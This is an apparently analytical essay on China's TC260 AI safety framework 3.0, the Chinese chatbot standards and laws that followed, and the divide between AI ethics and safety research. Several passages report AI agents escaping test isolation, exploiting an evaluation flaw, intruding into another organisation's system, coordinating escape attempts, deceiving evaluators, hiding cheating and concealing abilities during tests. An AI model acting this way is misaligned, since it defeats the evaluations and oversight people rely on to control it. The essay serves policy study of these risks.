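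TC260's description matches the OpenAI case in the aim of scoring well, the use of a flaw in the test environment, the escape from isolation and the intrusion into another organisation's system. TC260 published the framework about two months after the break-in, so the drafters almost certainly had it in mind, though they may have been thinking of other incidents too. In *AI 智能体失控风险*, an article in the business newspaper Economic Observer, Fang Yue (2026) grouped the OpenAI case with incidents at Anthropic in which agents also got out of test environments. In its second box, on autonomous cyberattacks, TC260 likewise says that advanced models have repeatedly broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

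A United Nations scientific panel later described the incident in similar terms. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (青州广电, 2026) reports that, according to the panel's first thematic brief, agents had broken out of isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to conceal their cheating. The brief appeared on 21 September, a week after version 3.0, so TC260 could not have taken the framework's wording from the brief.

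The box leaves out cooperation between agents. Thompson describes OpenAI's agents coordinating their attempts to get out and exchanging tens of thousands of messages. None of TC260's four items on agents covers agents working together, although an item under embodied AI covers groups of machines. A group is harder to supervise because each agent may do only a small and apparently harmless part of the work.

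Some people in China were already concerned about agents before the break-in. At the conference that Lai and Huang covered in their 8 July report, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said agents had widened the danger from technical failure to "decisions out of control" (决策失控), which he called an inherent risk (内生性风险). The incident therefore cannot have been the only reason for the new classification, though it gave TC260 a real case to describe.

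Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the start of the trouble even earlier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book of that name, they write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that August's findings were much worse than the company's first announcements. TC260 had access to both the early reports and the later findings, but gave the break-in only one sentence.

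TC260 also avoided making the problem an American one by leaving out OpenAI's name. Zhong, by contrast, argued that the break-in proved that US policy leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. If that policy caused the incident, Chinese laboratories would have little to learn from it. TC260's classification implies that models trained anywhere can behave this way, so Chinese developers have to test for it too. TC260's view has better support, because the method Zhong describes depends on a goal, software tools and a security flaw, none of which is peculiar to the United States.

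### How Wen Yuheng and officials explained version 3.0

The law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that large models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks at the end of 2025. In the interview that 杭州网 carried, Wen called the separate headings for agents and embodied AI a sign of a "structural shift" (结构性转变) in governance. People in the internet era brought activities from the physical world into virtual space, whereas what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world.

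Wen's account explains why TC260 would put agents and robots under separate headings. It does less to explain item 2.1.1(d), because a model that hides an ability during a laboratory test has not yet affected anything outside the lab. In China Daily's English excerpts, Wen argues that safety measures should match the particular risks found as a technology develops, and that innovation without safety could become destructive. Wen doesn't discuss deception or loss of control in those excerpts.

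Li Yangchun, an official quoted by 央广网, wanted evaluators to test AI systems throughout their life and keep updating the content, scope and setting of the tests as the technology develops. Wang Zhiwei, another official it quoted, called for more cooperation where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. Neither mentioned models that resist control, and the CAC's release notice, as carried by 新华网, refers only to keeping AI safe and controllable.

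Li's proposal is still relevant to deception, since a model is less likely to recognise a test it has not seen before. But changing the tests does not solve the problem. TC260 says in the box that unexpected behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations work at all. If so, company self-assessments, outside verification and government spot checks could all give the same wrong result, because the model would hide the same ability each time. The officials' remarks were short and made for television, so they may have left out points that appear in their technical work.

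### The Qiushi essay and concern beyond the committee

In November 2026 a much stronger warning appeared in Qiushi itself. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing also wrote that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. TC260 had expressed similar worries in its preface and first box.

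Qing put these dangers in the same paragraph as deepfakes, biased algorithms, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay introduces the escape of frontier models as more alarming than the rest, whereas TC260 does not rank its risks that way.

Qiushi's editors evidently meant to print the passage. On 27 November the journal's website published an extract under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, with the warning unchanged. According to a November post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

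The essay, Xi's speech, Zhao's remarks and the articles in the business press together show that concern about losing control of AI extends well beyond TC260. The essay counts against the view in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), published the day TC260 released version 3.0, that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". Smith could reply that frightening language is easy to write, and that a frightened government would restrict its own laboratories. An essay in a party journal can show which ideas are acceptable to the leadership, but it places no duty on companies and is not evidence of how many officials share the fear.

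The essay's purpose also affects how strong it is as evidence. Qing was arguing for international cooperation and against American export controls, and a danger that no country can handle alone helps that argument. The warning may still be sincere, since a government can fear a danger and also see a diplomatic advantage in discussing it.

Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning. The essay repeats Xi's call to keep AI under human control and recommends developing and sharing tools to detect risks, trace vulnerabilities and identify deepfakes. It calls for safety red lines but does not say where they should be. Rivalry between countries has made joint risk assessment difficult, so Qing suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing names no test that a Chinese laboratory would have to pass, or point at which it should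 stop training, when developing frontier models that might threaten human survival.

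## Which listed risks became standards and law, 2025 to 2026

Standards and laws are better evidence of which risks Chinese officials are ready to act on than essays in party journals, which can call for red lines without obliging anyone to observe them. Since version 1.0 of the framework appeared, officials have written detailed requirements for forbidden content, strict ones for personal data and looser ones for bias. They have done much less about the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and their main new standard for chatbots has no test for loss of control.

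### The standards plan of January 2025

Within five months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for turning it into standards, called the AI Safety Standards System. The draft was open for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System*, it covers all three kinds of inherent risk and all four kinds of application risk in version 1.0, and an annex matches the standards to the risks. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists five groups of standards: basic concepts, management, key technologies, testing, and products and applications.

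SESEC counts sixteen documents already published: twelve recommended national standards, one technical document and three practice guides. TC260 was preparing eight more, only one of them a mandatory standard.

The annex is weak evidence that any particular risk has its own standard. A single ethics guide, such as the one TC260 issued in 2021, could count as a match for every risk under version 1.0's ethics heading, from discrimination to AI that escapes control.

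SESEC also notes that technical documents may later become national standards. TC260 took that route with its requirements for chatbots and image generators.

### The standard for generative AI services

The first text was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), released on 29 February 2024, half a year before version 1.0 of the framework. Its successor is a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. CNCERT/CC, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

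GB/T standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow this one. It is meant to support the filing that the 2023 interim measures require of services that could sway public opinion, and a company that skipped the tests would have to convince the regulator in some other way.

Both texts list the same 31 risks in five categories. They suggest how many keywords a provider should include in its filter and how many test questions it should write. They also call for a separate set of questions the model should refuse. Each total below is the minimum for each risk multiplied by the number of risks.

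| Category | Risks | Share of list | Keywords | Test questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 26% | 1,600 | 400 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | 900 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 16% | No minimum | 100 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 23% | No minimum | 140 | No minimum |
| Answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services | 2 | 6% | No minimum | 40 | No minimum |
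| Sum of the category minimums | 31 | 100% | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |
| Minimum for the whole collection | | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

Discrimination has more entries than core values and slightly more test questions. The core values category is also only partly political. Three of its eight risks concern the state directly: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. The others are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. The keyword filter does give political content priority, requiring at least 200 terms for each core values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Providers can choose the remaining 7,500 terms freely.

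In the main test, an assessor draws at least 1,000 of the test questions and checks the answers by hand. A second check uses keywords or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The assessor then asks the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the second.

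The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse political questions. It has to train the model to discuss the political system within official limits, which is harder to engineer than blocking words.

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, with no separate mark for each risk. Suppose a provider writes the minimum of 2,000 questions, including 50 on gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. The model could give a sexist answer to every one and still pass, because the standard allows 100 bad answers. It could also pass after failing half of the roughly 200 questions on core values, if all its other answers were acceptable. A regulator handling a filing may be much less forgiving of bad answers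 on core values than of sexist ones, but both count equally toward the published pass marks.

### Content

The widest set of rules and standards covers content risks. The CAC and three other bodies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label to AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it. Sheehan and Singer count the labelling standards among those in TC260's January plan that officials put into effect within nine months.

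The measures partly address China Media Project's complaint that video companies removed AI labels for paying subscribers. They forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or hide a label. A provider may still supply a file without a visible label if the user requests it, but the provider must specify the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months.

The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law is the highest-ranking text to deal with AI by name. A new article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It combines ethics and safety in one sentence, as TC260 combines them in one list, but gives companies no specific duty and sets no penalty. The same amendment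 also raised the maximum fine from 500,000 to 10 million yuan for network operators that fail to stop prohibited information.

Enforcement has also concentrated on content and public-facing services. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 items of illegal material. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs or clone faces and voices without consent, so the campaign protected individuals as well as public order. *China TMT*, a technology-sector update from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes enforcement on AI and online platforms as significantly more intense in the last two months of 2025. Figures like the CAC's measure regulators' activity, but not how much illegal material remained or how many companies faced a serious fine.

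### Privacy

Privacy is covered by a full law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a company's turnover, well above the new maximum for prohibited content. GB/T 45654 adds tests for training data. A developer needs a person's consent, or another legal ground, before training on that person's information, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records.

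As written, these tests are stricter than the ones for content. When an assessor checks 4,000 items of training data by hand for illegal or unhealthy material, the data can pass with up to 160 failures. In a check of 4,000 items for personal information, every item containing any must have consent or another legal ground. If one item in a thousand broke that rule, a random sample of 4,000 would include at least one such item about 98% of the time, and the developer would fail.

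Few developers who train on web pages could meet this requirement through consent alone, because those pages name so many people. Compliance would depend largely on how broadly regulators interpret the other legal grounds, which include reasonable use of information that people have already made public. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

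Newer rules also protect what people tell a chatbot. Companion services may not pass users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). GB/T 45654 lets users of any generative service refuse to have their conversations used for training, and suggests making the setting reachable in no more than four clicks.

### Bias

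Providers have had a legal duty to prevent discrimination since the interim measures of 2023, and GB/T 45654 adds a way to test whether they meet it. Its nine entries on discrimination are the eight grounds named in those measures and one for other kinds of discrimination. This list is more systematic than version 1.0 of the framework, which spread bias over five items and left sex out of one of its lists.

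However, the test covers only what a model writes. Software that ranks job applicants could rank women below equally qualified men without ever producing an offensive sentence. None of the question collections requires an assessor to compare how the software ranks matched applications from men and women. An employer's internal ranking tool may also fall outside the standard, which concerns services that generate content for the public. The standard therefore measures the part of bias that most resembles content control, although biased decisions can do more harm than biased sentences.

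Ethics review could cover the remaining risks on the list. On 20 March 2026 several regulators jointly issued measures on AI ethics review, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises. An organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. The science ministry's trial measures of 2023 had already required such committees for sensitive research, so the main change is a set of rules specific to AI.

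A committee can consider questions that keyword filtering can't address, such as whether a hospital should use a system at all. It is also easier to satisfy, because its members usually work for the organisation whose project they judge and there is no set threshold for finding a project fair. Unless regulators publish decisions or punish poor reviews, outsiders will have trouble telling a careful committee from one that approves everything.

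### Misuse

Chinese law already punishes people who use AI for fraud, hacking or making weapons, because these acts are crimes whatever the tool. The labelling measures and the 2023 rules on synthetic media go further for fakes, requiring developers to make misuse harder beforehand. The most specific instructions for preventing misuse in weapons and cyberattacks are still in the framework, where TC260 advises developers to keep weapons data out of training.

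TC260-003 had gone a little further. Its general provisions told providers to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but attached no test to the instruction. GB/T 45654 has no general provisions chapter, and its main text omits the instruction.

The list of 31 risks doesn't fill the gap. It has entries for promoting terrorism and for "other content" that the law prohibits, and an assessor could put instructions for a nerve agent under either. But a provider could write all the required questions without asking about weapons. The security chapters mostly cover protecting the model from attackers, with checks for back doors and malicious inputs. They contain little about people using an intact model to attack others, the same weakness as in version 1.0's table of countermeasures.

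### Loss of control

The deleted sentence also covered loss of control. In 2024 TC260 wanted providers to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". Companies used the 2024 document when filing their chatbots, and its replacement mentions neither deception nor self-copying. The framework, by contrast, gave deception more attention over the same period, and by version 3.0 it listed deception of evaluators as a fault in the technology itself.

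The drafters may have dropped the request to be cautious because it didn't suit a national standard. Each requirement in GB/T 45654 comes with an assessment method, an expected result and a rule for deciding whether a company complies, and a request to be cautious has no such result. The drafters almost certainly knew about the subject. Hong Yanqing, who praised version 2.0 for bringing existential risks into policy, is listed as a drafter of the 2024 text, and Wang Yingchun, who wrote about humanity's survival on the CAC's website, is listed as a drafter of the 2025 text.

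Some of the remaining requirements could help by accident. Providers must have emergency measures for their models and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. The separation is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access. A laboratory could fully meet that requirement and still run a model that gets out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

The 2023 ethics review measures come closer because they impose a binding duty that concerns human control, requiring outside checks on some highly autonomous systems. An institution must first recognise that its project belongs on the list of those that need the checks, so the duty suits a system that steers trains better than a general model whose dangerous abilities nobody has found yet.

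The standard on risk grading might eventually connect loss of control to legal duties. TC260 called for drafters in September 2025 (SESEC translates the title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application"). In September 2026 TC260 was still setting out the grading method in an appendix to version 3.0, which suggests that the standard was not yet ready. The generative AI standard took twenty months to go from a finished technical document to a national standard in force. At that pace, counting from the call for drafters, the grading standard would apply from about May 2027. It would grade how dangerous a use is, but another rule would still have to set out what a developer must do.

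### The five risks compared

| Risk | Main instruments and rank | In force since | Threshold or test | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Interim measures on generative AI (departmental rule) | August 2023 | Filing for services that could sway the public | Filing with the CAC |
| | Labelling measures, with GB 45438 (mandatory standard) | September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels | CAC campaigns |
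| | GB/T 45654 (recommended standard) | November 2025 | 90% clean answers; 95% refusals | Used in filing |
| | Amended Cybersecurity Law (law) | January 2026 | Duty to stop prohibited information | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| Privacy | Personal Information Protection Law (law) | November 2021 | Consent or another legal ground | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| | GB/T 45654 | November 2025 | No unlawful item in the sample | Used in filing |
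| Bias | Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Steps to prevent discrimination | Filing with the CAC |
| | GB/T 45654 | November 2025 | Same pass marks as content; no test of decisions | Used in filing |
| | AI ethics review measures (joint ministerial measures) | Issued March 2026 | Review by a committee | Experts also review some high-risk work |
| Misuse | Criminal law (law) | Before the framework | No test of the model | Prosecution after the act |
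| | Framework 3.0 on weapons and cyberattacks (guidance) | September 2026 | None | None |
| Loss of control | Trial measures for ethics review (joint ministerial measures) | December 2023 | Outside experts check some autonomous systems | Through the institution's committee |
| | Framework 3.0 (guidance) | September 2026 | None | None |

A text's legal rank doesn't always match its practical effect. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law outranks every other text on AI, but it places no requirements on companies. GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but it probably affects engineers' weekly work more, since it calls for them to update the keyword list weekly and the test questions monthly.

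### Rules for companion chatbots

Emotional dependence on human-like AI, a harm outside these five, went from the framework into binding rules unusually fast. TC260 added it to the framework's list in version 2.0, in September 2025. By the end of that year, according to Bird & Bird, the CAC was planning measures on human-like AI services and TC260 was planning a practical guide. The CAC, the planning agency, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator published the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

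China's measures on human-like AI interaction services apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve lasting emotional interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Providers must remind users that they are talking to a machine, and remind them again, for example with a pop-up window, when they show signs of addiction.

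The list of forbidden conduct combines the concerns of several offices. 新华网's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists incitement against the state first, then content that encourages suicide, attempts to extract secrets or personal information, and emotional manipulation that leads users into bad decisions. Providers also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Southern Metropolis Daily's *今起施行，拟人不替代人！* (2026) adds that a service must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator in certain cases, including when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers also need an ethics review system, which brings an instrument from the science ministry's side into a CAC rule.

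These thresholds are easy to check, but the central ban, on inducing dependence or pleasing users too much, is not. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (2026), a legal commentary published five days before the measures took effect, Zhang Ying asks how a regulator would apply it. A friendly answer can be kind in one conversation and manipulative in another. Zhang also doubts the boundary between services, because people form attachments to general chatbots too. The commentary cites a review of 71 news reports that described 36 mental health crises linked to generative AI, some ending in suicide. An exemption for work assistants would miss such a case if the user had come to confide in the assistant.

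The regulators banned the conduct before they had an agreed way to measure it. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, acknowledged part of this problem in the Xinhuanet article, saying that officials still had to refine supervision and produce supporting standards.

### Are content rules ahead because they are easier to test?

Political content's place at the top of the table can be explained by earlier regulation and ease of testing, without assuming that the table ranks what the state values. China was regulating online content long before generative AI, so the CAC already had definitions, staff and working relations with companies when chatbots arrived. TC260-003, for example, defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types in earlier rules for websites. Content is also easy to sample, because an assessor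 can ask questions, read the answers and count the failures.

Loss of control is harder to test for. A model may recognise a test and hide its abilities, so a standards committee that set a pass mark today might certify dangerous models as safe. This difficulty explains much of why the risk has not become a standard. The filing system also does not cover models that a laboratory never offers to the public.

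It explains much less about weapons. A provider already writes 20 questions on each kind of forbidden content and counts how often the model refuses. It could do the same for nerve agents or malicious code with help from a few specialists. The test would be imperfect, since a patient user can break a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. But people get round political filters the same way, and the drafters tested those regardless. Some of the questions would be too sensitive to circulate, which is a reason to restrict access to them rather than leave the subject out.

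The companion rules also count against the explanation, because emotional dependence was a new concern for regulators and remains hard to measure. Regulators still put it into binding law within ten months of TC260 listing it. Public concern about children and a series of reported suicides abroad evidently mattered more than the lack of a test. The time regulators have spent on a risk and the ease of testing for it therefore explain the head start of content rules and much of the gap in rules on loss of control. But officials can also act quickly on a new risk that is hard to test for when they consider the harm urgent.

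### The planning agency's promise of a comprehensive law

China had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). It regulates AI through narrow rules, such as those on companion chatbots, which Southern Metropolis Daily calls an example of "small, fast and flexible" (小快灵) legislation. Officials had been promising broader legislation all year. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI Law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

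The agency repeated the promise with more detail on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. According to the fullest account, National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the government would review the rules regularly, adjust provisions that no longer fit, and give companies transition periods. It would also support sandboxes for different industries, with procedures for entering and leaving them. Developers and operators would disclose safety risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

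Wang named discrimination by algorithms, deepfakes and leaks of private information as public concerns, and promised better tracing of misuse and firm action against crime. In that account, Wang also mentioned emotional dependence and lost jobs, but not loss of control. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) itself presented the announcement as a response to the OpenAI break-in and to cases in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

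Incident reporting is the part that could matter most for advanced models. A laboratory whose model escaped a test environment would have to report it, and regulators would learn of near misses that test questions cannot reveal. How much they learned would depend on whether the duty covered models still in development, what counted as an incident and what happened to companies that failed to report. Wang spoke only of encouraging companies to report and gave no date for a draft. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposal for an AI law in October.

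## Whether a single list of risks prevents a split between ethics and safety

TC260 classifies discrimination and loss of control in one document, and the claim is that this keeps Chinese specialists in the two risks from forming rival groups. Nobody has measured whether such groups exist. Even if they don't, the joint list explains their absence only if two separate lists would have caused or worsened a split.

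A single list of risks might prevent confrontation between AI ethics and AI safety researchers and still leave specialists ignoring each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which the two groups relate to each other. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, they ignore each other. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and standards meetings but divide up the work and talk past one another. In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements and work together on problems that concern both.

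### How one list could keep specialists together

A joint list could work in at least four ways, and each should leave evidence.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Both groups describe their subject as a kind of 安全 risk, so neither can dismiss the other's as outside the field | Papers on both subjects that cite the framework and use its terms in the same sense |
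| One regulator | Both groups deal with the same officials, who settle disputes over priorities | Joint budgets, staff and inspections |
| One table of countermeasures | The same engineers carry out measures against both risks | Teams and tests that cover both |
| One grading scale | Officials compare the two risks directly | Published grades for both, and inspectors assigned accordingly |

There is little sign of the last two so far. Under version 1.0, one group of people would carry out the measures against discrimination and another would carry out those against loss of control. As of September 2026, TC260 had not finished a standard for assigning its five grades.

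A single regulator could even make rivalry worse, because the ethics side's complaint about diverted money and attention has more force when both groups depend on the same office for support. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this complaint the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### Three other lists that join the risks

If a joint list were enough to prevent a split, similar lists elsewhere should have prevented one too. Three well-known documents allow a comparison.

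The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI include safety, security, transparency, privacy protection and fairness. In July 2024 NIST added a profile that lists twelve risks of generative AI. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, counts access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the most significant.

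That risk also comes first in the profile, but only because NIST listed the risks alphabetically, as the table of contents in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* shows. "CBRN", the abbreviation for such weapons, comes before "confabulation", and "harmful bias" comes sixth. According to DLA Piper (2024), the bias item covers AI that perpetuates social disparities, and another covers people relying on AI too much. NIST's twelve risks include both bias and catastrophic misuse but not AI escaping human control, while TC260's list includes all three.

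The AI Risk Repository, from a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a closer match. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it from other people's classifications, and by March 2025 it held 1,612 risks from 65 of them. They sort each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They also sort the risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The first domain is discrimination and toxicity, and the last is the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

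The repository also shows that several other documents had already put unfair discrimination and AI pursuing its own goals on one list, as TC260 did. Of the 65 source documents, 63 per cent cover the first risk and 48 per cent cover the second. Those shares add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of the documents, or about seven, must cover both. If the two risks were included independently of each other, about 30 per cent, or twenty documents, would cover both.

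The third document is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments. The January 2025 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it covers bias and loss of control in neighbouring sections under malfunctions. The 2026 edition keeps the three classes, according to *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai.

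| Document | Arrangement | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Twelve risks in alphabetical order | Its own item | No item of its own |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains | First domain | Last domain |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Three classes | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| TC260's framework, version 3.0 | Three classes | Inherent | Deception is inherent; escape from control is derivative |

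### Whether the dispute continued

The dispute continued after all three documents appeared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give two examples of arguments from the confrontational papers. One, from a 2022 paper, is that fears about losing control assume AI works better than it often does. The other, from a 2024 paper that appeared after NIST's framework, is that talk of extinction hides present harms.

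The 95.4 per cent figure is good evidence that few papers deal with both fields, but weak evidence of hostility between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but their scoring counts any paper that doesn't seriously discuss the other field. A paper on noisy sensor data may have no reason to mention racial bias. A language model assigned the scores, and its agreement with the researchers was only moderate until they reconsidered some of their own judgements after seeing its reasons.

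Confrontational papers make up less than 1 per cent of the collection, even though it draws on fields with a well-known quarrel. Someone who searched Chinese technical papers and found almost no open conflict would therefore have found much the same as in the West.

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields are probably less separate than this suggests, because the study sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both. The figure also pools all six years, so it can't show whether mixed teams became more common after NIST published its framework.

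Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between ethics and safety research are more social and institutional than intellectual. Researchers in the two fields have separate conferences, departments and sources of money. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference is meant to unite them, tends to list their subjects under separate tracks in its calls for papers. If Roytburg and Miller are right, a common list doesn't address the main cause of the split, since researchers can agree that both kinds of risk belong on it and still never meet.

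A joint document can also become part of the dispute. Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, and cite the January 2025 report. That report has a section on bias, so their complaint can only be about how much attention bias received. But the report did bring together people with different views. One of its writers was Deborah Raji, who co-authored the 2022 paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as an example of confrontation.

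The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that any joint list is enough to prevent a split. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a list works when a powerful regulator backs it. No official enforces the MIT repository, and NIST's framework is as voluntary as TC260's, but Chinese companies also have to deal with the CAC. If that is why Chinese specialists cooperate, though, the regulator does more than the list to prevent a split.

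### Concepts: a habit older than the framework

Chinese officials were already covering fairness and human control in the same documents before the 2024 framework, as in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms and very probably TC260's practice guide of the same year. The framework can't have started this practice, but it could have strengthened it. If it did, we would expect later writers to cite the framework or use its categories. An engineering paper from 2025 and the Fudan report from 2026 allow a small test of this.

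In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call existing classifications of language model risks fragmented. They describe one line of research that traces risks to flaws in data, algorithms and models, and another that studies harm to fairness, the rights of groups and cultural values. The two use different terms, the first for engineers who repair systems and the second for people who work on ethics and policy. They have few links between them, so neither explains how a technical flaw leads to a social harm.

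Jia and colleagues mostly cite foreign research, so their complaint isn't proof of a split among Chinese researchers. But most of them work at a cybersecurity institute in Guangzhou, and they revised the paper in September 2025, a year after version 1.0 of the framework. They still considered the problem unsolved and did not cite the framework. Their scheme has two classes with almost the same names as TC260's in version 1.0, 内生安全 (inherent) and 应用安全 (application).

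Jia and colleagues classify poisoned training data and adversarial attacks as application risks because an outsider triggers them, whereas version 1.0 of the framework lists both as inherent risks. Two Chinese engineers could therefore agree that "inherent risks" need attention but have different problems in mind, which would limit how much a shared vocabulary helps bring specialists together.

The paper also grades different kinds of risk on a common scale. Jia and colleagues analysed 523 cases, 143 of them from China, and sorted them into 28 types of risk. They scored risks on damage, the number of people affected, how easily someone could repeat or exploit the problem, and how easily others could discover it. Systematic bias in lending or court decisions is graded "high", as is a hidden back door that makes a model produce forbidden content. An official could use such grades to defend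 spending as much on one as on the other.

However, the 28 types do not include loss of control. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks off the scale because such risks have a very low probability, complicated causes and deep uncertainty. They would have specialists assess these risks separately. This is sensible for a tool meant for everyday regulation, but it means their single scale for bias and cyberattacks leaves out the risk that is hardest to compare with either.

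The Fudan report starts from AI ethics, which Yang and colleagues, most of them philosophers, define as the moral principles and value judgements people follow in dealing with AI 安全 and risk. Under this definition, ethics is a way of handling safety problems, so asking which of the two deserves more attention makes little sense. The report treats biased algorithms as an ethical problem of present systems, and whether people can keep overall control as the ethical problem of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

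Yang and colleagues also use a present harm to argue about the future. Their main case is an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and killed himself two months later. His father then sued Google. They argue that the danger came from a relationship that changed how the man thought and felt, and that superintelligence could change human life in the same way on a much larger scale. A critic of long-term speculation could use the same case to argue that today's chatbots already need all the available attention, but Yang and colleagues don't see present harms and future risks as competing for attention.

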